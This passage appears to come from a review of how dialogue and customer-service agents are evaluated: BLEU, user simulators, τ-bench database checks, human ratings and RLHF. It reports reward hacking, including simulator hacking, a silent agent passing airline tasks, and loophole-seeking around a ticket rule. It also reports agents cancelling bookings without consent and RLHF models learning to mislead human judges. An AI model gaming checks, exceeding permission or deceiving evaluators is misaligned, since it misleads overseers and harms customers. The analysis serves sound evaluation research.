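In the last row of the table, the human dialogues have a much worse fluency score than the trained system and a slightly worse coherence score, so anyone relying on these two new scores alone would conclude that the system converses better than people do. Cheng and colleagues explain that models favour the most common patterns in the training data, which are easy for another language model to predict, while human clerks write more varied sentences. "Cote is cb21uf" and the phone number score 1.49, while a good human reply telling a customer to look out for a blue Tesla scores 1.38.

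Comparing scores before and after training is more informative, for the same reason that BLEU is more useful when compared against a checkpoint, but it is still weak evidence. Replacing the recorded users with the simulator changed MTTOD's fluency score by 0.30, even though MTTOD itself stayed the same, while reinforcement learning changed it by 0.08. The five training runs also varied considerably. The run with the highest success rate, 98.5%, had a fluency score of 0.79, the same as before training, and its coherence fell by only 1.4 points.

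Researchers could still use BLEU as a second check, because a policy trained with a simulator can also reply to the recorded contexts, where reference replies exist. Cheng and colleagues report BLEU for MTTOD before reinforcement learning but not after, so their results don't show whether reinforcement learning lowered it.

They did try to repair the language by rewarding it:

$$R=\text{Success}+\frac{\alpha}{\text{Fluency}}+\beta\times\text{Coherence}.$$

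In one version $\alpha$ was 0.1 and $\beta$ was 0, and in the other $\alpha$ was 0 and $\beta$ was 0.1. The body of the paper reports two runs of each version, and all four have better fluency and coherence than the average run trained on success alone. The appendix reports all five runs of each version, and their averages are less encouraging.

| Reward | Average success | Range over five runs | Fluency | Coherence |
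|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 91.0% | – | 0.79 | 97.1 |
| Success | 97.1% | 95.7–98.5% | 0.87 | 93.8 |
| Success and fluency | 90.8% | 79.6–96.9% | 0.83 | 93.9 |
| Success and coherence | 88.8% | 84.0–92.4% | 0.85 | 93.5 |

On average, rewarding coherence didn't improve coherence, and both versions lost the whole gain in success. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the instability and say that such rewards need more careful design.

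The size of the fluency term may be part of the problem. Improving the fluency score from 0.87 to 0.79 adds only about 0.012 to the reward, compared with 1 for a successful conversation. Every conversation, including the failures, now receives about 0.12. Because the published formula subtracts no baseline, training slightly reinforces failed conversations, which adds noise and gives the policy little information about good English.

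### How closely language models imitate customers

Since then, researchers have largely switched to general-purpose language models, which they instruct to play a customer. In 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* still described direct comparisons between simulated and human users as scarce, but several large ones appeared in 2026.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. They then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators, using the same agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and reached 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

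The simulated customers were easier to serve than real people. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Only 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulators also tended to give all the relevant details at once and to politely try another approach when something went wrong, whereas a person might complain. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". In a small trial of 50 tasks, they told a simulator about these differences and asked it to behave more like a person. Some habits improved, but its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

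A lower success rate doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic, either. Four models built specially to imitate people or users all produced lower success rates than humans did, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the choice of simulator alone can move an agent's success rate by almost nine points, from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 of the shop tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rate with a simulator averaged 50%. With the American participants it averaged 45.2%, but larger differences in both directions partly cancelled out in that average. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and with only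 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

Some of this is probably chance. Each task's difficulty was estimated from just five runs, and a task that failed all five would probably succeed occasionally in more runs with the same simulator. But chance is a poor explanation for the differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulator predicted the second figure less accurately.

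Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. The human customers more often caused the failure themselves, for example by misunderstanding the task or following only part of it. A policy that trains with a simulator gets little practice at recovering from such mistakes.

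Newer models don't seem to have closed the gap. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, report that an agent built on GPT-5.5 succeeds between 82.4% and 84.4% of the time when three leading models play the customer, and 63.6% of the time with people. The human figure matches the one from Zhou and colleagues, whose agent was the older GPT-5.2. If it comes from that experiment, part of the gap is due to GPT-5.5 being a better agent.

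### Customers who never walk away

The participants in these studies were paid to follow instructions, so they wouldn't lose interest in a task such as returning a lamp, as a real customer might. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) therefore used 2,790 real conversations between an automated sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment.

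Chen stopped each sampled conversation at several points and asked a language model to write the customer's next message. Another model classified both the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). On average, the simulated messages scored only 0.09 points higher than the real ones for customers who eventually paid, but 0.40 points higher for those who didn't. Simulated non-buyers showed resistance in 13.5% of their messages, compared with 25.1% for real non-buyers, and weighed up the purchase in 40.1%, compared with 21.9%.

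Chen also told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive. This reduced the average error to a fifth, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers remained nearly as large. The simulator could now sound uninterested, but it didn't correctly predict which people would be, so it made the buyers too reluctant.

This resembles what happened in the 2017 negotiation game. A persistent agent does well with a simulated partner who stays in the conversation, but a real partner leaves. After a sales pitch, Chen's simulated customers were considering the purchase 75% of the time and the real ones 45%, so a policy trained with the simulator would learn that pitching works better than it does. Chen didn't train such a policy, and one company's customers may not be typical, but a reward-seeking agent would exploit an error in this direction.

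### Training with one simulator and testing with people

*LOGIGEN* (2026) uses the term "user-simulator hacking" for an agent learning phrases that draw hints or favourable answers from a particular simulator. Training rewards then keep rising while the agent gets no better at the task. In that paper, an agent trained with a nearly deterministic simulator got worse, while one trained with a more random version of the same simulator did not. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes a similar risk with simulators that agree with the agent's mistakes.

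The best test of how much the choice of simulator matters is *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, by Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026). They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on real users' messages to chatbots. Two other language models judged each conversation and provided the reward.

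Then 283 people used pairs of assistants side by side for writing tasks, such as blog posts, and chose the better reply at each turn. The table gives the judges' scores out of 100 with each simulator, and how often people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one.

| Assistant | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with simulator trained on real users | Preferred by people |
|---|---|---|---|
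| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with simulator based on real users | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people couldn't tell the trained assistant from the untrained one. Suh and colleagues also tried larger models as role-players but found no significant improvement. Larger simulators trained on real users' messages did produce better assistants, at least on an automatic benchmark.

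Suh and colleagues suggest testing each assistant with simulators that weren't used to train it, as a cheap substitute for a human study. This test would have ranked their two assistants correctly, but it would have overstated the improvement in the weaker one, which gained 12 points with the unfamiliar simulator and nothing with people. The same judge models scored both simulators' conversations, so the assistant may have learned to get high scores from those judges as well as to suit the simulated user.

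In the newest work, Phan and colleagues trained a simulator on human conversations and gave it 13 awkward habits, such as changing its requirements halfway through or refusing to clarify a request. Agents trained with this simulator averaged 29.5 across nine unfamiliar simulators, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and they did better with all nine. Phan and colleagues didn't test the trained agents with people, which is a reason for caution about these results.

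## Service agents scored by the final state of a database

τ-bench, the customer-service test that Zhou, Sun and colleagues used to compare people with simulators, has no placeholders or reference replies. The agent is a language model that serves the customer by calling software tools. Some of these calls change a database, for example by cancelling a reservation. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with an annotated copy that shows how it should look. For some tasks, the program also searches the agent's replies for facts the customer needed.

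Let $D$ be the final database, $D^*$ the annotated one, and $O$ the set of required facts, which may be empty. Then

$$\text{pass}=1 \iff D=D^*\ \text{and every } o\in O \text{ appears in the agent's replies.}$$

*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) reports the two halves separately, as a database rate and a communicate rate.

### One airline task, scored by hand

In one task, a simulated customer named Mia Li wants to change her latest reservation so that she flies to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the agent can't make the change, she wants to cancel the reservation and book a new one. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets and allows customers to cancel them only within 24 hours of booking.

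The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket, booked at 18:00 on 14 May. The task is set at 15:00 on 15 May, 21 hours later, so the agent can still cancel. The correct final database therefore contains a cancelled reservation to Los Angeles and a new one to San Francisco. The table shows how the check would score five invented agents, assuming that the task has no required facts and that the software doesn't enforce the policy itself.

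| What the agent does | Final database | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the rule, asks for consent, cancels and rebooks | correct | pass |
| Writes that it has rebooked the flight, but calls no tool | unchanged | fail |
| Cancels and rebooks, but for two passengers | one passenger too many | fail |
| Changes the old ticket directly, against the policy | changed ticket, no cancellation | fail |
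| Cancels before asking, rebooks correctly, recites the baggage rules three times | correct | pass |

For bookings, this is much better than the placeholder check because the booking has to exist and have the right details. A booking the customer didn't want also makes the two databases differ, so an agent can't improve its score by making extra bookings.

Like the search for placeholders, the search for required facts never penalises extra text. It also doesn't measure tone or detect false statements about anything outside $O$, such as a wrong baggage allowance. Gibberish is less likely to pass than on MultiWOZ, because the simulated customer responds to what the agent wrote and has to understand enough of it to continue.

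The check also ignores how the agent reached the final database state. The last agent in the table cancelled a ticket without permission, like the greedy agents that CASPI sometimes produced, and it passed because it correctly guessed what the customer would agree to.

### Passing by doing nothing

Suppose Mia Li had booked four hours earlier, so that 25 hours had passed and the agent could neither change nor cancel the ticket. The agent should then refuse and leave the database unchanged, but an agent that never replies would produce the same final state.

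Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned immediately without doing anything passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the shop tasks. On the airline tasks, it beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which passed 35%. In one of the 19, a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent is supposed to look up the ticket and refuse the request, but the task has no required text, so an agent that does nothing also passes.

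Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that printed all the data it had. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks, because a few tasks leave the database unchanged and require only trivial text, such as "4". The agent did the same thing as the reciter in the hotel example, but with a whole database instead of five placeholders.

An agent could learn to do nothing if the same check provided its training reward. Suppose a weak agent completes 20% of the airline tasks that require a change and correctly leaves the database alone in 40% of the rest. Its average reward is 0.62 × 0.20 + 0.38 × 0.40, or about 0.28, whereas it would earn 0.38 by saying nothing. *MUA-RL* (2025) already applies reinforcement learning to conversations between users and tool-using agents, and tests the results on τ-bench and its successor. Anyone who opened a transcript would notice a completely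 silent agent, but one that refused slightly too often would be harder to spot.

Some real agents score well below 38%. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*, a public leaderboard, lists GPT-4.1 at 16% and DeepSeek's R1 at 10%. R1 passed only five tasks, so it must have failed at least 14 of the 19 that a silent agent would have passed. Unless technical errors ended those runs, R1 changed the database when it should have left it alone. A low score on this benchmark can therefore mean that an agent does damage as well as failing to help.

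### Repairs

Zhu and colleagues examined ten agent benchmarks in detail. Seven had flaws in how they judged outcomes, seven had flaws in the tasks themselves, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. The proposed repairs are items on a checklist for designers, not a patch for τ-bench:

- Required facts should be too complex to guess, and listing every possible answer shouldn't pass.
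- A text search should handle negation, so that "not refundable" doesn't count as "refundable".
- The correct final state should be complex enough that a trivial change can't produce it.
- Reports should include the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

The last repair is the easiest. A reader who knows that a silent agent scores 38% will interpret a score of 35% differently. Making the final state more complex doesn't help with refusals, because the correct result of a refusal is an unchanged database. Telling a good refusal from silence requires checking something other than the final state, such as whether the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer why it couldn't help.

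Besides the two original checks, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) can score a task by whether the agent made required tool calls, whether the final state meets certain conditions, or whether a statement about the conversation is true, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue".

Barres and colleagues also added a telephone-support domain that an agent can't pass by staying silent. The customer has tools too, including one that turns airplane mode on or off on a simulated phone. Each task combines small faults. For each fault, one function creates it, another repairs it, and a third tests whether the phone works. A program verifies that the tests pass after all the repairs and that the task remains unsolved until then. They generated 2,285 tasks and selected 114.

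Success in the telephone tasks depends only on tests of the final state. An agent can therefore get the phone working by an unexpected route, but the tests can miss unwanted changes that a comparison of whole databases would catch. If no test covers roaming charges, an agent that needlessly switches on roaming could still pass.

The answer keys also contained errors. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks, 24 of the 50 have known faults in their grading or specification. Some keys contain the wrong passenger details. Others contradict the policy, for example by cancelling flights that it forbids agents to cancel. An agent that follows the policy fails those tasks, and training on them would reward breaking it. Zhu and colleagues missed these errors in their assessment of τ-bench, which gives it full marks for verified answer keys, citing the benchmark's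 own paper, and for having a unique correct database after each task.

### A permitted route that the check marked as failure

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025) describes a case in which the assumption of a unique correct database failed. In an airline task from τ²-bench, a distressed customer wants to move a basic economy booking by two days, and the correct response in the answer key is to refuse. The policy lets every passenger change cabin, including those in basic economy, and lets passengers in other cabins change flights, so Claude Opus 4.5 proposed upgrading the ticket first and then moving the flights. The final database didn't match the key, so the benchmark recorded a failure.

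Anthropic presents the solution as legitimate, creative problem solving, but acknowledges that clever ways around constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts. Its technical report on the model, the system card, describes the behaviour less favourably. A passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5* lists two "loopholes", the cabin upgrade and cancelling a booking to make a new one, which the model treated as different from a modification. The behaviour lowered the model's scores and seemed to come from empathy with customers in difficulty. The model had not been told to look for loopholes.

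This is arguably good service. Each step is allowed, and the customer pays the airline for the better cabin. Mia Li's task depends on a similar manoeuvre, since the agent can't modify her ticket and has to cancel and rebook. If cancelling and rebooking is correct within the 24-hour limit, getting around the ban on changes can't be wrong in itself.

The argument for calling it gaming is based on the purpose of the rule. An airline charges less for basic economy because the customer gives up the right to change flights, and it may not want its agents to explain how to get that right back. The system card also mentions that the model could downgrade the ticket again afterwards. Doing so would be much harder to defend, because the customer would end up with a changed basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids.

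Under either reading, this is not reward hacking on the benchmark, because the model's score went down. Calling it gaming is more plausible if the proxy is the wording of the airline's policy and the true objective is what the airline meant by it.

Anthropic also found that the behaviour stopped when the policy stated explicitly that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification. This favours the milder reading, because a model trying to evade the rule would have had a reason to keep looking for a way round it. The model seems to have interpreted the original wording as permission, and to have followed the policy's intention once it was stated.

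The problem probably extends beyond one airline rule. Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) argue in *DRIP-R* that real policies often allow several valid interpretations, while agent benchmarks are mostly designed as if there were only one. They built a retail benchmark around such ambiguities. A check that accepts only one final database state marks every other defensible reading as a failure, much as BLEU with a single reference penalizes valid replies that are worded differently. If the check also supplied the training reward, the agent would learn to stop acting on those other readings.

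### What can take the place of BLEU

In March 2026, Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released *τ³-Bench*, a revision that corrects many of the old tasks using audits by Amazon and contributions from Anthropic and others. It also adds a banking domain, where the agent has to find the relevant rules in 698 documents. Success there still depends on whether the agent updated the database correctly, not on "how polished or convincing the conversation sounds". At release, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed about 25% of the banking tasks, and about 40% when given the exact documents it needed. Newer models have since appeared, so these figures are only a starting point.

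Without reference replies, researchers need other evidence alongside the success rate, such as how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats a task. τ-bench reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all $k$ independent runs of a task, averaged over the tasks. An agent with a 70% chance of passing each task on any one run has a pass^4 of $0.7^4$, or about 24%.

Running an agent repeatedly on the same task can reveal rare errors. If an agent cancels the wrong booking in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing the error at least once is 5% with one run and 64% with 20. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) therefore argues that audits based on one run are, by design, unable to detect the damage agents do. But repetition can't expose a flaw in the check itself. The do-nothing agent scores 38% for every value of $k$, so at $k=4$ it would beat an agent that passes each task 70% of the time.

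Princeton HAL has removed the 24 faulty airline tasks and scores agents on the remaining 26, with separate ratings for qualities including consistency and compliance. The table shows five of the 13 agents listed in March 2026, in order of overall reliability.

| Rank | Accuracy | Consistency of outcomes | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.1% | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 78.5% | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 72.3% | 0.58 | 0.86 |
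| 6 | 59.2% | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 32.1% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Consistency is a poor guide to quality here, since the agent in twelfth place is more consistent than the one in second, presumably because it keeps failing the same tasks. Compliance is more useful. It mostly rises with accuracy, but the fifth agent is 13 points more accurate than the sixth and complies less well. That resembles a high success rate beside a low BLEU score, and it is a reason to read the fifth agent's transcripts. It is not strong evidence of gaming, because each of the 26 tasks accounts for almost four points of accuracy.

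A reader with limited time could start with the tool calls that change the database. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared these with calls that only look something up. On the airline tasks, each additional deviation in a database-changing call reduced the odds of success by up to 92%, which would lower an 80% chance of success to about 24%. The scoring method partly explains this, since it compares databases and a wrong lookup doesn't change one. An agent that pads its replies or cancels before asking may show no deviation in its database-changing calls except in their timing.

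*Beyond Task Success* (2026) directly grades the steps an agent takes. For each of 191 long tasks, people drew up a graph of all the evidence an agent might legitimately need. A program matches the agent's tool calls to this graph, credits calls that obtain evidence or prepare for obtaining it, and reports how much of the activity was useful. The graph partly serves the purpose of BLEU's reference reply, but it doesn't prescribe wording. It carries a similar risk, since an agent may look wasteful if it finds a way to do the task that the people who drew the graph didn't foresee.

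Model judges can assess what the database doesn't record, such as whether the agent explained a refusal or asked before cancelling, but they make elementary mistakes. In WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites, one question asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. Zhu and colleagues found that the judge accepted an answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, when the correct answer was 63. The judge also accepted an empty reply on tasks with no valid answer, so adding a judge doesn't by itself stop an agent from passing without replying. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing a judge's accuracy and consistency before relying on it, and designing it to resist reward hacking.

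## What human evaluation shows that the metrics miss

People can also judge a dialogue system, and what they notice depends on what they see. In the cheapest design, they rate single replies, with or without the preceding conversation. They can also read finished dialogues and judge each one as a whole. In the most expensive design, each person talks to the system to achieve an assigned goal, such as booking a cheap hotel.

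A rater can reject "TR1234 is leaving Cambridge on Sunday on Sunday on TR1234" from that reply alone, but needs the earlier turns to see that "I have booked your taxi, and the reference number is 7GAWK763" is a mistake because the user never said where they were going. A finished dialogue also reveals habits that build up over several turns, such as giving the same address four times. But if the user's lines come from the recorded corpus, the rater is judging a conversation that never took place. Only tests with live users can show someone giving up after asking a question three times and getting polite answers that don't help.

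Researchers have seldom used the more revealing designs, such as having people judge full dialogues. Of the 13 MultiWOZ systems that Nekvinda and Dušek compared in 2021, seven had only automatic scores, four had human ratings of single outputs, and two had human judgments of full dialogues. Part of the reason is technical. People can't converse normally with a system that writes placeholders such as [hotel_phone] instead of real values, and a system that expects the true dialogue state needs a separate program to track it in live conversation.

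### Ratings of single replies

Ramachandran and colleagues tested CASPI, their method of learning a reward for each turn, by showing ten people 100 random turns from the test set. For each turn, the raters saw the preceding conversation and anonymised replies from several systems, and scored each reply from 1 to 5 for appropriateness (whether it suited the context) and fluency (whether it was coherent and comprehensible).

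MinTL with CASPI scored highest for appropriateness, and its fluency was similar to that of plain MinTL and SimpleTOD. LAVA was rated poorly, although its success rate of 81.8% was well above MinTL's 74.9%. These ratings led Ramachandran and colleagues to suspect LAVA of reward hacking.

The ratings are evidence against LAVA, but they don't show whether reinforcement learning caused the problem. LAVA uses a small recurrent network, whereas MinTL and SimpleTOD start from large pretrained language models, so LAVA's replies might have scored badly even without reinforcement learning. Rating LAVA's supervised checkpoint on the same 100 turns would have helped separate the two explanations.

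A second, more striking comparison is between a CASPI system trained on 5% of the conversations, about 420, and DAMD trained on all of them.

| System | Training data | Inform | Success | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMD | 100% | 72.79% | 60.45% | 16.93 |
| MinTL with CASPI | 5% | 89.69% | 69.47% | 13.33 |

The CASPI system beats DAMD by 17 points on inform and nine on success, but people gave it a poor score for appropriateness. Of the three metrics, DAMD did better only on BLEU, so in this case a low BLEU score beside a higher success rate did accompany worse replies. The reward may not be the cause, because plain MinTL trained on the same 5% of the data has a BLEU score almost as low, and raters might have disliked its replies just as much.

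Ramachandran and colleagues then added human feedback to training. They trained two copies of the system on 5% of the data, from different random starting points, and had both reply in 40 training dialogues. A person compared each pair of results. The researchers trained the reward network on a mixture of these comparisons and the usual automatic ones, then used the new reward to train a new system on the same 5% of the data.

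People rated the new system higher on appropriateness and fluency, and its appropriateness was now comparable to the fully trained DAMD's. This large improvement took only 40 comparisons, which suggests that a person can quickly point out faults the metrics ignore, such as a booking nobody asked for.

The test was small, though, with three raters and 24 dialogues. Suppose each rater scored every dialogue once and the scores had a standard deviation of one point. Two systems would have to differ by about 0.3 points for the gap to be distinguishable from chance, even if all 72 scores were independent. If the three raters mostly agreed about each dialogue, the gap would have to be nearly 0.6. A system described as "comparable to DAMD" could therefore be noticeably better or worse. Ramachandran and colleagues also don't report how often the new system booked too early, so the ratings don't establish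 that this greedy behavior stopped.

### The latent-action policy meets live users

In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested 16 whole systems, assembled from published parts, in conversation with a simulated user on a fixed set of 1,000 goals. They then hired 100 crowd workers to talk to each of five systems. One of the parts was the latent-action policy of Zhao and colleagues, which had passed the success check in 79.2% of recorded dialogues and had a BLEU score of 12.8.

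This policy needed a separate component to interpret the user before it could hold a conversation. Takanobu and colleagues tried two. One used BERT, a pretrained language model, to identify what the user wanted, and handwritten rules to update the dialogue state. The other, SUMBT, predicted the state directly from the user's words. They also combined each with a handwritten policy that picked its sentences from the human corpus. The last column shows how appropriate the workers rated the replies, out of 5.

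| System | Success with simulator | Success with people | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, handwritten policy | 80.9% | 62% | 3.69 |
| BERT, latent-action policy | 47.7% | 23% | 2.41 |
| SUMBT, handwritten policy | 27.8% | 27% | 2.91 |
| SUMBT, latent-action policy | 40.4% | 14% | 2.49 |
| DAMD | 48.5% | 23% | 2.65 |

A policy with a 79.2% success rate on the corpus succeeded with fewer than one in four live users. Errors in understanding the user can't account for all of this gap, because the handwritten policy reached 62% with the same BERT component. With SUMBT, the latent-action policy scored 13 points higher than the other policy in simulation but 13 points lower with human users.

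This drop doesn't prove that the policy had gamed the check, because DAMD, which had no reinforcement learning, also fell to 23%, from a corpus success rate of 60.4%. Much of the drop therefore seems to be an ordinary effect of moving from transcripts to real conversation, including mistakes in replacing placeholders with values. Takanobu and colleagues didn't test the latent-action policy's supervised checkpoint, so nobody knows whether reinforcement learning made it better or worse for people.

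In the same study, the neural network that worded the handwritten policy's replies had a BLEU score of 51.6, against 33.1 for sentences picked from the corpus. Both scores are high because the wording component had been told what to express. But the policy's success rate with the simulator was 43.0% with the neural network, against 80.9% with the corpus sentences. Takanobu and colleagues suggest that missing or unnecessary details in a reply matter more than its BLEU score.

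They still recommend simulators for early development. For the five systems in the table, simulated and human results had correlations between 0.46 and 0.72, which they describe as moderate, but simulation greatly overestimated success. A competition on the same dataset produced a similar mismatch. *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (Kim, Galley and colleagues, 2019) reports that a system with a handwritten policy came first with the simulator, at 88.80% success. People preferred a different system, based on GPT-2, which had a success rate of 68.32%.

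### A critic that predicts success

Live tests are too expensive to repeat after every change to a system. Lubis and colleagues looked for a substitute that needs only recorded conversations. They trained a critic, a network that estimates how likely a dialogue is to succeed if a given policy handles it. The critic learns to satisfy

$$Q(s_t,a_t)\approx r_t+\gamma\,Q\big(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1})\big),$$

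where $s_t$ is the situation at turn $t$, $a_t$ the reply given there, $r_t$ the reward, $\gamma$ a discount factor and $\pi$ the policy under test. The reward is 0 until the end of the recorded dialogue, then 1 if that dialogue succeeded. The estimate for each turn therefore builds on the estimate for the next one, and information about success spreads backwards from the end. A policy's score is the average estimate over the opening turns of the test dialogues.

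The critic avoids the mismatched conversations of the ordinary success check because the history keeps the clerk's earlier replies and only the current reply comes from the policy. Its predictions for replies unlike anything a clerk wrote are guesses that tend to be too high, so Lubis and colleagues make several predictions with random parts of the network switched off and keep the lowest.

The comparison used 400 conversations with paid users for each of four systems. LAVA + PLAS is a variant of LAVA that uses a critic's estimate as its reward instead of the success check. AuGPT and HDSA did not use reinforcement learning.

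| System | Corpus success | BLEU | Critic | Simulator success | Human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuGPT | 67.2% | 17 | 52.45 | 83.3% | 90.75% |
| LAVA + PLAS | 73.4% | 14 | 51.76 | 45.3% | 63.00% |
| LAVA | 94.8% | 12 | 48.95 | 40.0% | 63.25% |
| HDSA | 74.5% | 20 | 49.00 | 25.9% | 55.25% |

AuGPT had the lowest success rate on the corpus but by far the highest with human users. LAVA beat its variant by 21 points on the corpus, but people found the two equally successful. The 21-point gap evidently reflected something that didn't matter to users, as one would expect from training on a flawed check.

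The comparison with AuGPT is harder to interpret because AuGPT tracks the dialogue state itself and started from a pretrained language model, while the other three systems relied on a separate tracker that got the full state right only 52% of the time. HDSA, which used the same tracker as LAVA but learned only by imitation, had a success rate 19 points lower with people than on the corpus. LAVA's was almost 32 points lower. The tracker and other difficulties of live conversation could therefore explain a good part of LAVA's loss, but probably not all of it.

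Lubis and colleagues report that the critic's scores had a correlation of 0.755 with human success and 0.713 with users' overall ratings. The simulator's success rate correlated more strongly with both, at 0.991 and 0.984. But with only four systems, a high correlation can easily arise by chance. If two unrelated scores follow normal distributions, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely for a sample of four. A value at least as far from zero as 0.755 would occur about one time in four, and one at least as far as 0.991 about one time in a hundred. LAVA also ranked last on the critic's scores, although users had more success with it than with HDSA.

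The results were more worrying when a critic supplied the reward. The LAVA variant scored higher than LAVA in evaluations by the critic and the simulator, but it had no advantage in human evaluation. One pair of systems can't show that the variant exploited the critic, but the pattern is familiar and suggests retesting a critic after a policy has trained on it.

### Users who don't know that they failed

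Users reported the human success rates in that table themselves. Such reports can be far from the facts, as a competition described in *AuGPT* (Kulhánek, Hudeček and colleagues, 2021) shows. Crowd workers talked to each system and said whether they had succeeded. The organisers then checked the information the workers had received against the database.

| System | Success according to users | Success after database check | Average |
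|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.4% | 56.8% | 69.6% |
| AuGPT | 82.6% | 62.0% | 72.3% |
| Winner | 79.4% | 70.2% | 74.8% |

More than a quarter of the baseline's dialogues that users judged successful turned out to have failed when someone checked the facts. A user who receives a plausible phone number cannot tell that it belongs to another restaurant or is not a real number. By the users' judgement alone, the winner would have ranked last of these three systems.

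Kulhánek and colleagues also had experts hold 130 conversations with a later version of AuGPT and record every mistake. The most common mistake by far was inventing a value, which happened 21 times. In five cases, the system failed to ask for information it needed. One user had booked a train ticket for one person and then wanted a table at a restaurant. The system asked for the day but not the size of the party, and booked a table for one. The sentence confirming the booking was flawless, and AuGPT's BLEU score of 17.2 is among the better ones on MultiWOZ. The mistake resembles the premature booking that worried Ramachandran and colleagues, but AuGPT had never trained on a task reward.

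*Joint System-Wise Optimization for Pipeline Goal-Oriented Dialog System* (2021) uses a stricter procedure. Its 20 testers had to write down every detail they had requested, and a dialogue counted as a success only if their answers matched the database. This catches replies that give the right number unintelligibly as well as replies that give a wrong number clearly. The handwritten system that had reached 62% with Takanobu and colleagues' workers scored lower in this test, though the testers were also different. In *JMultiWOZ* (2024), which introduces a similar dataset in Japanese, crowd workers still judged for themselves whether they had reached their goal within 20 turns, including in dialogues with GPT-4.

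Live users can also show when details that look like padding are useful. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *A Hybrid Task-Oriented Dialog System with Domain and Task Adaptive Pretraining*, noticed that some users didn't trust a short confirmation of their train booking and asked follow-up questions, which could derail the conversation. The researchers added a program that rewrote such replies to list the departure, destination, time, number of people and price. They say this helped a great deal with human users, and their system tied for first place in the competition. The extra details would probably have lowered its BLEU score, and an F1 score could have counted some of them as errors.

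### When approval becomes the reward

In most of these tests, people judged policies that had not learned from those judgements, but the 40 comparisons in CASPI went into the reward. Developers train large language models in much the same way, by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate replies, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the policy learns to score well with that model. A policy that learns from approval can raise its score by doing the job better or by becoming more convincing.

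In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared human judgments with known correct answers, so they could tell when a judge was wrong. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

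The judges were fallible from the start. Their verdicts on the programs correlated at 0.63 with each other and only 0.49 with whether the programs were correct. Wen and colleagues designed the programming reward to imitate how such people evaluate programs, giving a point to any program that passed the two easiest tests. For the questions, they tried one reward model trained on judgements of similar answers and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

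| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. The last two columns cover only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier problems can't explain the increase. The judges also spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds, against 540 before) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain it either.

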